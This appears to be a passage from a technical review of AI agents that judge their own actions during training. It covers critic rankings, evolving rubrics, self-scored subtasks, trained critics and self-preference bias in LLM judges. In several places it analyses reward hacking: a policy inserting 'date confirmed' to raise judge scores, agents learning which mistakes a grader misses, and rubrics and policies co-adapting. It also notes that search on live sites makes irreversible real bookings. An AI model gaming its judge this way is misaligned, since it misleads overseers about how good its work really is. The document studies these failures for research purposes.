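With a threshold of 0.3 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the pairs are A over D and B over D. The search found that only A leads to a correct booking, but because of the critic's mistake, no pair ranks A over B. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the pairs are A over B and A over D, and the policy learns the right date.

Putta and colleagues support the method with a theorem about what DPO learns from values like these. If the chance that one action beats another follows a logistic curve in the difference between their values, the best policy under DPO is

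$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

The trained policy can only be as good as $Q$. Suppose the reference policy chooses actions A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. A would become almost 800 times as probable as B with the search values alone, but only 2.3 times as probable with the equal-weight average. In practice the method always prefers the higher value and drops close pairs, so these figures only illustrate how much a wrong ranking can weaken the signal from a good search.

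A ranking is most helpful when the search has produced little evidence about which action is better. If the agent has tried B and D once each and both failed, the outcomes can't separate them, but the critic can still score a flight search higher for being closer to what the user wanted. This must happen often on long tasks, where one mistake near the end makes every earlier step count as part of a failure.

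| | Xie and colleagues | iTool | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | The current policy | The current policy | A frozen copy of the base model |
| What the judge returned | Probability of "correct" | Weighted grade | Ranking |
| Did the judge see an answer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the self-score entered | Added to the outcome | Added to the outcome | Averaged with the search value |

### How much did the ranking add?

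On OpenTable, Putta and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct with and without the critic's ranking:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole attempts | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on single steps, with search values from outcomes only | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on single steps, with the ranking included | 81.7% |

The ranking accounts for 6.5 points of the 9.9-point gap between whole-attempt DPO and the full method. Unlike the iTool results, this is direct evidence that a model's unaided ranking of its own proposed actions can improve its training. Better labels may not explain the whole gain, however. The ranking separates actions whose outcomes are tied, so it probably also produced more training pairs. If it also steered the search, the two runs would have explored different pages.

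The system relied on a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4-V, to judge outcomes on OpenTable. GPT-4-V received a condensed history and a screenshot of the last page, and checked the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had clicked to complete the reservation. Putta and colleagues also tried Llama as the judge, but human checks showed that a model with vision classified success much more accurately.

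In one of the paper's illustrations, the user asks for a table for two on 17 June, but the agent's sample plan selects 22 May and four people. The mismatch is presumably an editing slip, but it is the kind of error this judge had to catch.

GPT-4-V probably produced the reported success rates as well. Putta and colleagues describe its verdict as their success metric and name no other scorer, although they don't explicitly say what graded the final tests. If GPT-4-V graded both the training runs and the final tests, an agent could have raised its measured success by learning which mistakes GPT-4-V overlooks. Using the same scorer throughout makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this problem, because a more effective training method may also teach the agent more of those mistakes. A different model produced the ranking, which makes it less likely that overlooked mistakes account for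 all of the 6.5 points. An independent check of the actual bookings would have shown whether they do.

On WebShop, where a program checks success, the full method beat the DPO baseline by 0.9 points, or about 10 of the 1,087 test tasks, which could easily be chance. The trained agent scored either 41.5% or 38.4%, because the paper gives two different figures for the baseline.

Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to WebShop's shorter tasks, on which the final outcome gives the policy enough to learn from. That's plausible, but the two tests also used different models. WebShop's critic came from xLAM-v0.1-r, a weaker model that completed none of the OpenTable tasks when the researchers tried it there, so it may have been a worse judge.

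### Searching on live websites

Search helped more when the agent could also use it during the test. On WebShop, it raised the untrained model's success rate from 28.6% to 48.4%, a larger gain than any of the training produced. The trained agent with search reached 50.5%, about the same as the average person (50.0%). One reason training alone helped less is that the agent trained with DPO nearly always chose from the first page of results and ignored the button for the next page. On OpenTable, search raised the full Agent Q's success rate from 81.7% to 95.4%.

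These results may overstate how well the agent would perform for a user. The search that Putta and colleagues describe backs up a success signal after every pass. If the search at test time received the same signal, the agent could try a booking several ways and learn from the grader which attempt worked. That signal isn't available when an agent books a table for a real user.

Search also requires much more computation. If an agent considers five actions at each of 14 steps, about the average length of an OpenTable task, a single path takes 70 proposals and 56 ranking queries, compared with 14 decisions in an ordinary attempt. Every further pass adds more. Even iTool's small trees took seven hours per round on eight graphics processors. Training on the results of a search spreads that computation over later tasks, because the agent can then act without searching each time.

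A more serious problem is that tree search assumes the agent can return to an earlier state. Trying call B and booking the flight wastes one pass in a simulator, but on a live site it buys two tickets for the wrong month. The agent tries actions in the order the critic ranks them, so the critic's mistakes have consequences before any outcome can correct them. OpenTable's success criteria include completing the reservation, so the 600 successful attempts would have been 600 real bookings unless the researchers blocked or cancelled them.

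A restaurant booking is usually easy to cancel, unlike a payment or an email. Putta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent exploring by itself may make many mistakes that are hard to reverse, which limits where their method is safe to use. They suggest adding separate safety critics and keeping people involved in training. They also propose training the critic, which stayed frozen while the policy improved, and looking for less risky search methods.

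iTool avoids the danger by searching over synthetic conversations, but its judge then needs a reference answer. Other later methods score single steps without a tree. In the turn-level version of GRPO from *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, the rewards at a given turn come from separate attempts, so the agent never has to undo anything. The self-assessments that Wang and colleagues use as rewards also need no return to an earlier state. What these methods give up is the shared starting point. By the third turn, one attempt may be choosing between fares while another is still looking at hotels, and a higher score for the first may reflect its better position instead of a better action.

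## Can the agent and its judge be trained together?

A frozen judge can get worse at its job without changing at all, because the agent's mistakes change. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct flight searches, 10% of calls with a missing passenger number or the wrong tool, and 90% of calls with a misread date. Training removes most of the errors that the judge catches:

| | Correct calls | Missing number or wrong tool | Misread date | Share of wrong calls accepted |
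|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 600 | 100 | 21% |
| After training | 850 | 50 | 100 | 63% |

The signal $J$, the gap between the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong calls, falls from 0.59 to 0.17.

A judge that shares the policy's current weights keeps up with the agent, but a rising score may then only mean that the judge has become more lenient. This leniency is harmless if it raises every score in a group equally. For example, adding one point to every Madrid call would raise the average but leave the GRPO advantages unchanged, because they depend only on differences within the group.

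A judge does more damage when it is generous only to some outputs. Suppose the policy starts writing "date confirmed" before each search without checking anything, and the judge adds two points whenever the phrase appears. Training makes the phrase more common, so scores rise while the number of correct bookings stays the same. If the policy and judge share weights, training may also strengthen a mistake they both make. An update that makes the policy more likely to read "3/4" as 4 March probably does the same to the judge.

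Systems that update the judge therefore need evidence other than the judge's own opinion, such as a known answer or a test result.

### A rubric that goes out of date

*When the Critic Falls Behind* studies the problem of outdated judging without training any weights. The system instead revises the agent's harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control rules around the language model. The same model attempts the tasks, judges its own attempts against criteria that it proposes and revises, and plans changes to the harness.

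In each round, the model writes factual reports on the agent's attempts and uses them to propose new criteria. Each criterion must describe something the agent does, because an agent that did nothing would satisfy a prohibition. The judge then labels each attempt against each criterion, and the system measures how well violations predict failure. One of its measures is

$$P(c) = \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{violated}) - \Pr(\text{fail} \mid \text{applicable})$$

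Suppose a criterion requires the agent to establish the user's date format before searching. It applies to 20 attempts, of which 10 fail. The agent violates it in eight attempts, and seven of those fail, so $P$ is 7/8 − 10/20, or 0.375. The system retires an active criterion if $P$ stays below 0.10 for three rounds. It suspends one that the agent has almost stopped violating, and restores it if the violations return. The ten most useful criteria guide the next changes to the harness.

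This calculation explains why the judge's prompt leaves out the task's outcome and includes the instruction "Do not try to infer whether the run ultimately succeeded". If the judge were told that a booking had failed, it might look harder for violations, and $P$ would then partly reflect hindsight. The blinding is imperfect because the judge reads the whole trajectory, which may end with an obvious error message.

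The researchers tested several versions with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five kinds of task, including software engineering and office work. These are the average success rates:

| Version | Tasks used to revise the harness | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 54.6% | 44.2% |
| Revised without a rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Revised with a fixed rubric | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Revised with an evolving rubric | 62.4% | 53.7% |

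With a fixed rubric, the agent did little better on unseen tasks than before any revision. A published example from office work suggests that this is because the useful criterion changes between rounds, so a rubric from the first round would miss most of what matters later. In the first round, the useful criterion was whether the agent had run the scripts it wrote. By the fourth, it was whether the output file existed under the right name, and by the eighth, whether the agent checked that a file existed before trying to read it.

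The evolving rubric beat the fixed one on unseen tasks in all five areas. The evidence that a fixed rubric is worse than none is weaker, since the fixed rubric did better than no rubric in three areas. Its average was lower because of office work (a difference of 5 of 50 tasks) and coding (7 of 86).

Task outcomes and a separate set of validation tasks both anchor the system. The outcomes determine which criteria it keeps. It adopts a new harness only if the harness raises the validation score by more than a set threshold, so a bad verdict may waste a proposal but can't change the agent by itself.

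### Kimi K2 updates its critic on checkable tasks

*Kimi K2* describes a judge whose weights change. The model, which has about a trillion parameters, is trained with a self-critique reward on tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. K2 writes several responses, then acts as the critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs.

The critic uses three sets of rubrics. The first expresses the assistant's basic values, the second is meant to prevent reward gaming, and human annotators wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh the criteria against its own priorities, except for any that the developers make mandatory.

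K2 first learned to judge from collections of preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the developers continually update the critic using K2's attempts at verifiable tasks, such as mathematics and programming. They expect this to improve its judgement of subjective work too. That is plausible for some qualities, such as whether an argument follows, but a correct solution to an equation gives the critic little evidence about whether a short story is dull.

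The technical report calls both the policy and the critic K2, but it also refers to "the critic model" and does not make clear whether the two share one set of weights.

K2's training on tool use included a different kind of judging. The developers collected more than 3,000 real tool definitions and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. Other models simulated the users and the tools. Each task had a rubric listing its success criteria and expected patterns of tool use, and a model judge kept only the trajectories that met the criteria. The developers then used these trajectories for supervised fine-tuning.

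This is filtering, and the report identifies the judge only as "LLM-based", so it isn't evidence that K2 can reward its own tool calls. It is easy to confuse this filtering with the self-critique reward because both use rubrics.

The main results don't show how much self-critique helped. K2 scored 66.1 on Tau2-Bench and 76.5 on ACEBench, two tests of tool use, but these scores reflect all its training. It also won 85.0% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena Hard, compared with 72.8% for the next-best model in the evaluation. The reward was designed for tasks like creative writing, but Arena Hard also uses a model as its judge. The evaluation compares K2 with other developers' models, so we would need a version of K2 trained without self-critique to measure its effect. We would also need the critic's accuracy on subjective tasks before and after its updates on verifiable ones to test the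 central idea.

### SERA writes the rubric before the work begins

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to judge subtasks that it invents. Their method, SERA, lets the agent delegate part of a task to a copy of the same policy, called a child, which can also delegate. A program can check whether the whole task succeeded, but the subtasks often have no ready-made check.

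When the agent delegates a subtask, it also writes a short rubric with weighted criteria. The rubric can't change after the child starts work, so the parent can't fit the criteria to what the child did. Afterwards, the policy scores the child's work in a separate call:

$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 otherwise, $c_j$ is the score from 0 to 1 on criterion $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The scorer receives the child's trajectory and the environment's final state, but not a verified pass-or-fail result.

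Suppose the parent asks a child to find two seats to Madrid on 3 April. It assigns weights of 0.5 to the date, 0.3 to the number of seats and 0.2 to including a fare. If the child returns fares for two seats on 4 March, the score is 0.5. A strict pass-or-fail check would give it 0. But if the parent misread the original request, and the rubric specifies 4 March, the same result will score 1.

The score becomes the child agent's reward, while the top-level agent's reward is the verified outcome of the whole task. Lyu and colleagues train rubric writing on verified subtask outcomes rather than on task success. They argue that if task success were the reward, rubric writing and problem solving could adapt to each other, raising scores without improving the work.

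To do this, they copy the environment at the moment of delegation and run the subtask eight times. A program or an outside model labels each attempt as a success or a failure. For every pair in which attempt $i$ succeeded and attempt $j$ failed, the rubric incurs the loss

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j)$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin. With a margin of 0.2, a success that scores 0.9 and a failure that scores 0.5 give a loss of 0. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and training skips the group.

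Of every 20 updates, 16 train the agent to act, two train it to write rubrics, and two train it to delegate. The delegation reward is the share of the lowest-level subtasks that a delegation led to, and it applies only if the whole task succeeds.

### How much did training the rubrics help?

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in two simulated environments. In TextCraft-Synth, the agent crafts objects from recipes, and a program can check every subtask. In TextWorld-Sync, several copies of the agent prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program checks the finished meal, but an outside language model has to label the subtasks.

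The baseline, RAO, also trains agents to delegate, but it uses the outside pass-or-fail verdict on each subtask directly as the reward. The figures are average success rates over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Training | Source of subtask rewards | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | Program or outside model | 68.93% ± 0.78 | 51.93% ± 1.42 |
| RAO plus rubric training | Program or outside model | 72.47% ± 0.16 | 45.62% ± 0.46 |
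| Untrained self-rubrics | Policy | 72.26% ± 0.18 | 51.10% ± 0.15 |
| Trained self-rubrics | Policy | 74.84% ± 1.41 | 60.26% ± 1.16 |
| Full SERA | Policy | 74.31% ± 0.90 | 65.07% ± 3.48 |

Untrained self-rubrics did surprisingly well. On TextCraft-Synth they beat rewards from an accurate program, probably because they gave partial credit. On TextWorld-Sync they came within a point of rewards from an outside model, without any outside subtask labels.

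Training the rubrics then added 9.2 points on TextWorld-Sync. Most of the gain came from tasks the researchers classed as hard, where success rose from 15% to 46%. The reward for delegation added another 4.8 points, but that gain concerns how the agent divides up tasks, not how well it judges them.

Lyu and colleagues argue that because the same weights judge and act, learning to judge subtasks makes the agent better at solving them. The second row of the table partly tests this, since the policy there learned to write rubrics but never used them as rewards. Its success rate rose by 3.5 points on TextCraft-Synth but fell by 6.3 on TextWorld-Sync. So learning to write rubrics doesn't reliably improve the agent by itself, and the larger benefit seems to come from using better rubrics as rewards.

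When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for spreading scores apart to their rubric training, average success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.84% to 65.77%, and success on hard tasks fell from 80% to 52%. Such a reward needs no labels and avoids tied groups, which give GRPO no training signal. But a rubric that scores successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1 has the same spread as one that does the opposite. A rubric can also create a large spread among equally bad attempts by rewarding something irrelevant.

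### Did SERA beat an outside judge?

Lyu and colleagues say their trained 4-billion-parameter policy supplies better rewards than a leading outside model, Kimi. They base this on a comparison in TextCraft-Synth:

| Who wrote the rubrics | Who scored the work | Rubric training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | No | 72.26% ± 0.18 |
| Kimi | Policy | No | 71.41% ± 0.37 |
| Kimi | Kimi | No | 73.10% ± 1.11 |
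| Policy | Policy | Yes | 74.84% ± 1.41 |

The trained policy leads Kimi by 1.74 points. With three runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 1 point, so the lead could be chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the policy's rubric writing was trained on verified outcomes and Kimi's was not. Without that training, the policy did slightly worse than Kimi. A fairer test would train Kimi's rubric writing in the same way, or at least give Kimi examples of verified successes and failures.

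On TextWorld-Sync, RAO's subtask rewards come directly from an outside model. Trained self-rubrics beat them by 8.3 points, far more than the variation between runs. The rubrics had also learned from an outside model's labels, so the result suggests that such labels are more useful for training a judge than as rewards. The full SERA method made about 36,000 calls to the outside model, compared with 148,000 for RAO, but training took 24 hours instead of 13.

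Lyu and colleagues also used the trained policy during testing to choose between two attempts at each subtask. This raised its success rate on TextWorld-Sync from 65.07% to 67.50%. Using Kimi to apply the rubrics instead did about as well, at 67.29%. Both gains are smaller than the variation between the runs without selection.

### A critic that gives advice

In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that writes advice instead of giving scores. Their search agent can stop and ask for feedback. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then acts as the critic, reading the search so far and suggesting what to do next. The agent's basic reward depends on whether its final answer is correct, so the critic can't raise it merely by approving of the agent's work.

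The agent also has to learn when to ask for feedback. For each question, Liu and colleagues compare the success rates of attempts that requested feedback and attempts that didn't, and add a share of the difference to the reward for asking. If three of five attempts with feedback succeed and one of three without it does, the difference is 0.27. This may underestimate the value of feedback, because an agent is more likely to ask when its search is already going badly.

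When an attempt succeeds after feedback, the actions before the request get less credit than those after it. Otherwise, training would reinforce the search that went wrong as strongly as the recovery.

An outside model, Kimi-K2.5, provided the initial training examples. It found the point where each failed search went wrong, then wrote advice and a continuation, and the researchers kept the examples that reached the right answer. After that, training alternated between 100 steps of reinforcement learning for the agent and a round of DPO for the critic. Each DPO pair contained advice from a successful and a failed attempt at the same question, where the agent had asked for feedback at a similar point. The advice from the successful attempt was marked as preferred. Some of these labels must be wrong, since an attempt can succeed despite bad advice.

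Liu and colleagues then updated only one role at a time. They measured the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, and averaged two measures of answer accuracy:

| What they updated | Score after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither (starting model) | 67.7 |
| Critic only | 71.3 |
| Agent only, with a frozen critic | 83.6 |
| Both | 86.6 |

Agent-only training peaked at 84.2 and then declined, which is consistent with a frozen critic going out of date. In the joint run, the feedback was at first mostly about misread results and confused entities, but later it was more often about repeated queries and redundant tool calls.

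The researchers also paired agents with critics from different rounds. From the third round on, each agent did best with the critic from its own round, and the final critic wasn't the best one for every earlier agent. When the final agent was paired with the original critic, its score fell from 86.6 to 83.6. The agent trained with a frozen critic also scored 83.6, so on this test the benefit of joint training disappeared without the matching critic.

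Liu and colleagues conclude that the critic had adapted to the agent's changing mistakes. But the agent may also have learned to follow its current critic's particular kind of advice, and swapping critics can't distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the benefit may have come from the agent and critic sharing weights. Reinforcement learning without the DPO stage reached 85.9 on the same measure. If the current model answered the feedback requests in that run, as the design implies, most of the 3-point gain over a frozen critic came without separate critic training.

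### A copy that the researchers refresh

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise between a frozen judge and one with live weights. The policy learns both to write tools and to use them. It receives four solved problems and writes a Python function and its schema. An evaluator, a copy of the policy, then tries to use the tool on 16 harder problems.

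The evaluator sees only the schema, and the reward is the share of problems the evaluator answers correctly through a successful tool call. The researchers periodically copy the policy's latest weights into the evaluator, which stays fixed between updates.

This evaluator acts as a test user. If the policy wrote a flight tool with a "date" argument without specifying its format, the evaluator might enter "3/4" when the code requires "2026-04-03", and the tool would receive little reward. The results are checked against known answers, although a language model sometimes has to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

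Refreshing the evaluator seemed to help considerably. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached 78.3% accuracy on unseen types of reasoning problem with refreshes and 66.9% without them. On the types used in training, it reached 86.6% with refreshes and 80.3% without. Tam and colleagues don't report how much the difference varies between training runs, but the 11-point difference on unseen types is large.

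A tool with an ambiguous schema could still do well in this setup if the policy and its copy resolve the ambiguity the same way, for example by both putting the month first in dates. Tam and colleagues' tests with other models make this less worrying. LFM2.5-350M, a much smaller model from another developer, scored 11.6% on unseen problem types without tools and 42.9% with the tools that the trained policy wrote. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with those tools (74.5%) than with its own (71.9%).

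A separate judge scores the quality of each tool's code and schema. The paper's introduction describes the judge as periodically refreshed, but the experiments identify it as an outside 30-billion-parameter model. Tam and colleagues also tried using the policy, Qwen3-8B, to score its own tools:

| Test | Untrained model | Outside quality judge | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar reasoning problems | 72.6% | 79.4% | 74.7% |
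| Unseen reasoning problems | 72.2% | 81.7% | 85.9% |
| Questions about tables | 42.4% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Questions about images | 17.3% | 28.7% | 16.3% |

The self-judge gave the best result on unseen reasoning problems but removed the entire gain on images. Both versions used known answers in training, so the experiment compares ways of judging quality but doesn't test whether self-judgement can replace checking against those answers.

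The version with the outside quality judge also improved at calling existing tools. Its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, excluding web tasks, rose from 43.3% to 55.8%, even though its training included none of the benchmark's tool definitions.

### What does the anchor control?

These systems update different things, and their anchors control different parts of the judging:

| System | What changes in the agent | What changes in the judge | Anchor |
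|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Critic Falls Behind* | Prompts, tools, memory and control rules | Rubric | Task outcomes and validation tasks |
| *Kimi K2* | Weights | Weights | Results on verifiable tasks |
| Lyu and colleagues | Weights | Shared weights, and a new rubric for each subtask | Labels from a program or an outside model |
| Liu and colleagues | Weights | Shared weights | Correct final answers |
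| Tam and colleagues | Weights | Evaluator's weights, at each refresh | Known answers |

Scores can drift even when an anchor covers the right tasks. SERA's ranking loss trains the order of the scores but not their level. If the policy scores a success at 0.9 and a failure at 0.5, and later scores them at 1.0 and 0.6, the loss doesn't change.

In GRPO this extra 0.1 would cancel out, but SERA calculates each child's advantage by subtracting the average verified result of other attempts at the whole task from the child's self-score. If 30% of those attempts succeed, a child with a self-score of 0.7 has an advantage of 0.4. If the judge becomes 0.1 more generous, the advantage rises to 0.5, and training reinforces the child's actions more strongly. On very hard tasks, where almost every attempt fails, nearly any child with a positive self-score gets a positive advantage.

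Lyu and colleagues don't report whether self-scores continued to agree with verified outcomes as training went on. If the two diverged, that can't have inflated the reported success rates, because a program checked the final results.

The anchor can also be wrong. On TextWorld-Sync, the "verified" subtask outcomes are an outside model's judgments, and the paper doesn't report how accurate they are. If a similar model labelled flight searches and read "3/4" as 4 March when the user meant 3 April, the ranking loss would teach the policy to write rubrics that prefer the wrong date.

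## Does the model favour its own style?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, so a high score is evidence of bias only if we also know what score the output deserved. If a judge gives its own flight search 9 out of 10 and another model's search 7, its own search may have been better.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated lists of story ingredients from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each list. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap in its own favour, giving its own lists 4.88 on average and the others 3.79. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's lists among the best, so the gap may partly reflect their quality rather than a preference for its own style. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own lists 0.90 points lower than the others.

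### Separating bias from quality

One solution is to compare the judge with a fairer one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, treat a judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus a bias. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and a rival's, and $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own answer, the judge picks itself with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$. A fair judge would do so with probability $\sigma(\delta)$, so the measure of bias is the average difference over all requests $x$:

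$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Chen and colleagues use the combined verdicts of three outside models as a stand-in for a fair judge, which can't be observed directly. On 100 pairs of answers, this reference agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

Checking a model's choices against a reference can reverse the conclusion about self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. This suggests self-preference when compared with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, but shows that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers when compared with the reference, which picked them 54.5% of the time.

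A judge can score high on this measure because it judges poorly, even if it doesn't favour its own answers. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct credited itself with 41.7 percentage points more wins than the reference did. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, picking each winner at random would produce a 42-point gap without any self-preference. The gap was only 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version, which may be fairer or may just be better at judging. Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

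In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. They first excluded any judge that couldn't pick the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. They then looked only at pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, whose average scores from two outside models differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. The matching is rough because the two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

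### Bias on checkable criteria

A program can replace the reference judges on some tasks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses two benchmarks with such tasks. IFEval contains instructions like "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests. The researchers turned each instruction and test into a yes-or-no criterion, and 12 models judged whether their own and one another's outputs met each criterion.

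Their measure uses only the criteria that an output fails. It divides the share of its own failures that a judge approves by the average share it approves for unrelated models. If a judge approves 30% of its own failures and 20% of theirs, the ratio is 1.5, while a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for five of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
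|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio clearly above 1. On IFEval, 11 were above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two. So an objective criterion doesn't prevent the bias, though the size of the bias depends heavily on the judge and the task.

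GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5 agreed with the unit tests 97% of the time, so it rarely approved other models' failures, and dividing by that low approval rate gives a large ratio. For example, approving 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would give a ratio of 20.

A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74, but gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Difficulty therefore seems to explain some of gpt-oss-120B's result but much less of GPT-5's.

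A unit test can show that a verdict is wrong, but not that the judge liked the style of the code. If GPT-5 misunderstood the problem when writing the program, it may have misunderstood it in the same way when judging the program. The ratio counts such shared errors as self-preference.

### Why would a judge favour its own work?

The judge might recognise its own text. According to Chae and colleagues' summary, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. But a judge might claim a program as its own because the program looks right to it, in which case approval would cause the recognition.

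Wataoka and colleagues (2024) proposed that judges favour text that is predictable to them (low perplexity). A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so the judge could favour it without identifying its author. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing outputs of similar perplexity. In the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, so predictability doesn't explain all of the bias there.

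Chae and colleagues removed the models' own wording by having each model choose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model repeated this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a list 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If familiarity drives self-preference, judges should have favoured their own lists.

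On average, the judges didn't favour their own lists. After the researchers adjusted for list quality and each judge's strictness, judges rated their own lists 0.181 points higher on the 7-point scale. However, two of the ten judges each gave nearly every list one of two adjacent scores, and without those judges the difference was 0.003. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the bias vary between them also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences between judges, so individual judges may still favour or penalise their own work.

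The third proposed cause is that the judge is told who wrote what it is rating. Chae and colleagues took pairs of lists that a judge had rated almost equally and labelled each list either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made no significant difference. Most judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

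The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals whose style another model had evened out. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A label can evidently shift a judge's expectations in more than one direction.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that statements about who wrote insecure code hardly changed models' ratings of it. Average ratings under different statements typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. The effect for research proposals is small enough to fit within that range, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

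### What if every candidate comes from the same model?

These experiments measured verdicts and didn't train an agent on them. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but leave the test to future work. What follows is therefore reasoning about the training methods, not a report of results.

In most self-training, the policy writes all the candidates, so a uniform bonus for its own work cancels out in comparisons, just as a judge's general leniency does. Self-preference is therefore less of a problem in self-training than in a public ranking of models, where only one model gets the bonus.

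A bonus for the policy's most typical output doesn't cancel. Suppose the judge's score is the quality $q(y)$ plus $c \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that more predictable outputs score higher. With the same penalty for moving away from the reference policy as in DPO, the best policy for this reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

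With $c = \beta$, training squares the original probabilities before it takes quality into account. If the policy opens 70% of its attempts with "Let me search for flights" and 30% with an equally good sentence, training raises the first to 84%. This does little harm beyond making the agent more repetitive. But a preference that seems to concern only style can also reinforce a mistake. If the policy reads "3/4" as 4 March in 70% of its attempts, and the judge's scores don't otherwise depend on the date, training raises call B to 84% too.

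GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can exaggerate even a tiny bonus of this kind. If four equally good attempts score 8.1, 8.1, 8.0 and 8.0 because of their phrasing, they get advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

A uniform bonus also matters when developers compare scores with a fixed standard. If the judge adds a point to every score, a filter that accepts scores of 8 or more will let through a call that deserves a 7. SERA has a similar weakness because it compares a self-score with an average of verified results.

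The bonus does the most obvious harm when the policy's calls are compared with examples from other sources. Suppose a human-written search deserves 8 and the policy's search deserves 7. A 2-point bonus raises the policy's search to 9, so it becomes the preferred example and DPO trains the policy away from the human one. LoopTool similarly compares the policy's call with an existing label, although its judge was a related model.

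Using a related model as the judge isn't necessarily safer than having the policy judge itself. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120B's ratio was 8.95 for outputs from GPT-5, a related model, and 5.97 for its own.

### How much room for style does a tool call leave?

A judge has much less style to recognise or prefer in a tool call than in an essay, because the tool's schema fixes the names of the arguments and often their format. Two models searching for two seats from London to Madrid on 3 April may produce exactly the same call. Style can still show in some arguments, such as a web search query or the text of an email.

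A full trajectory has more style because the reasoning before each call and the final answer are ordinary prose. The number and order of the calls can also be characteristic. For example, one model might check the exchange rate before every booking, and a judge with the same habit could mistake the extra call for thoroughness. Chae and colleagues' lists show that choices can identify a model even without any prose, though their judges didn't favour familiar choices on average.

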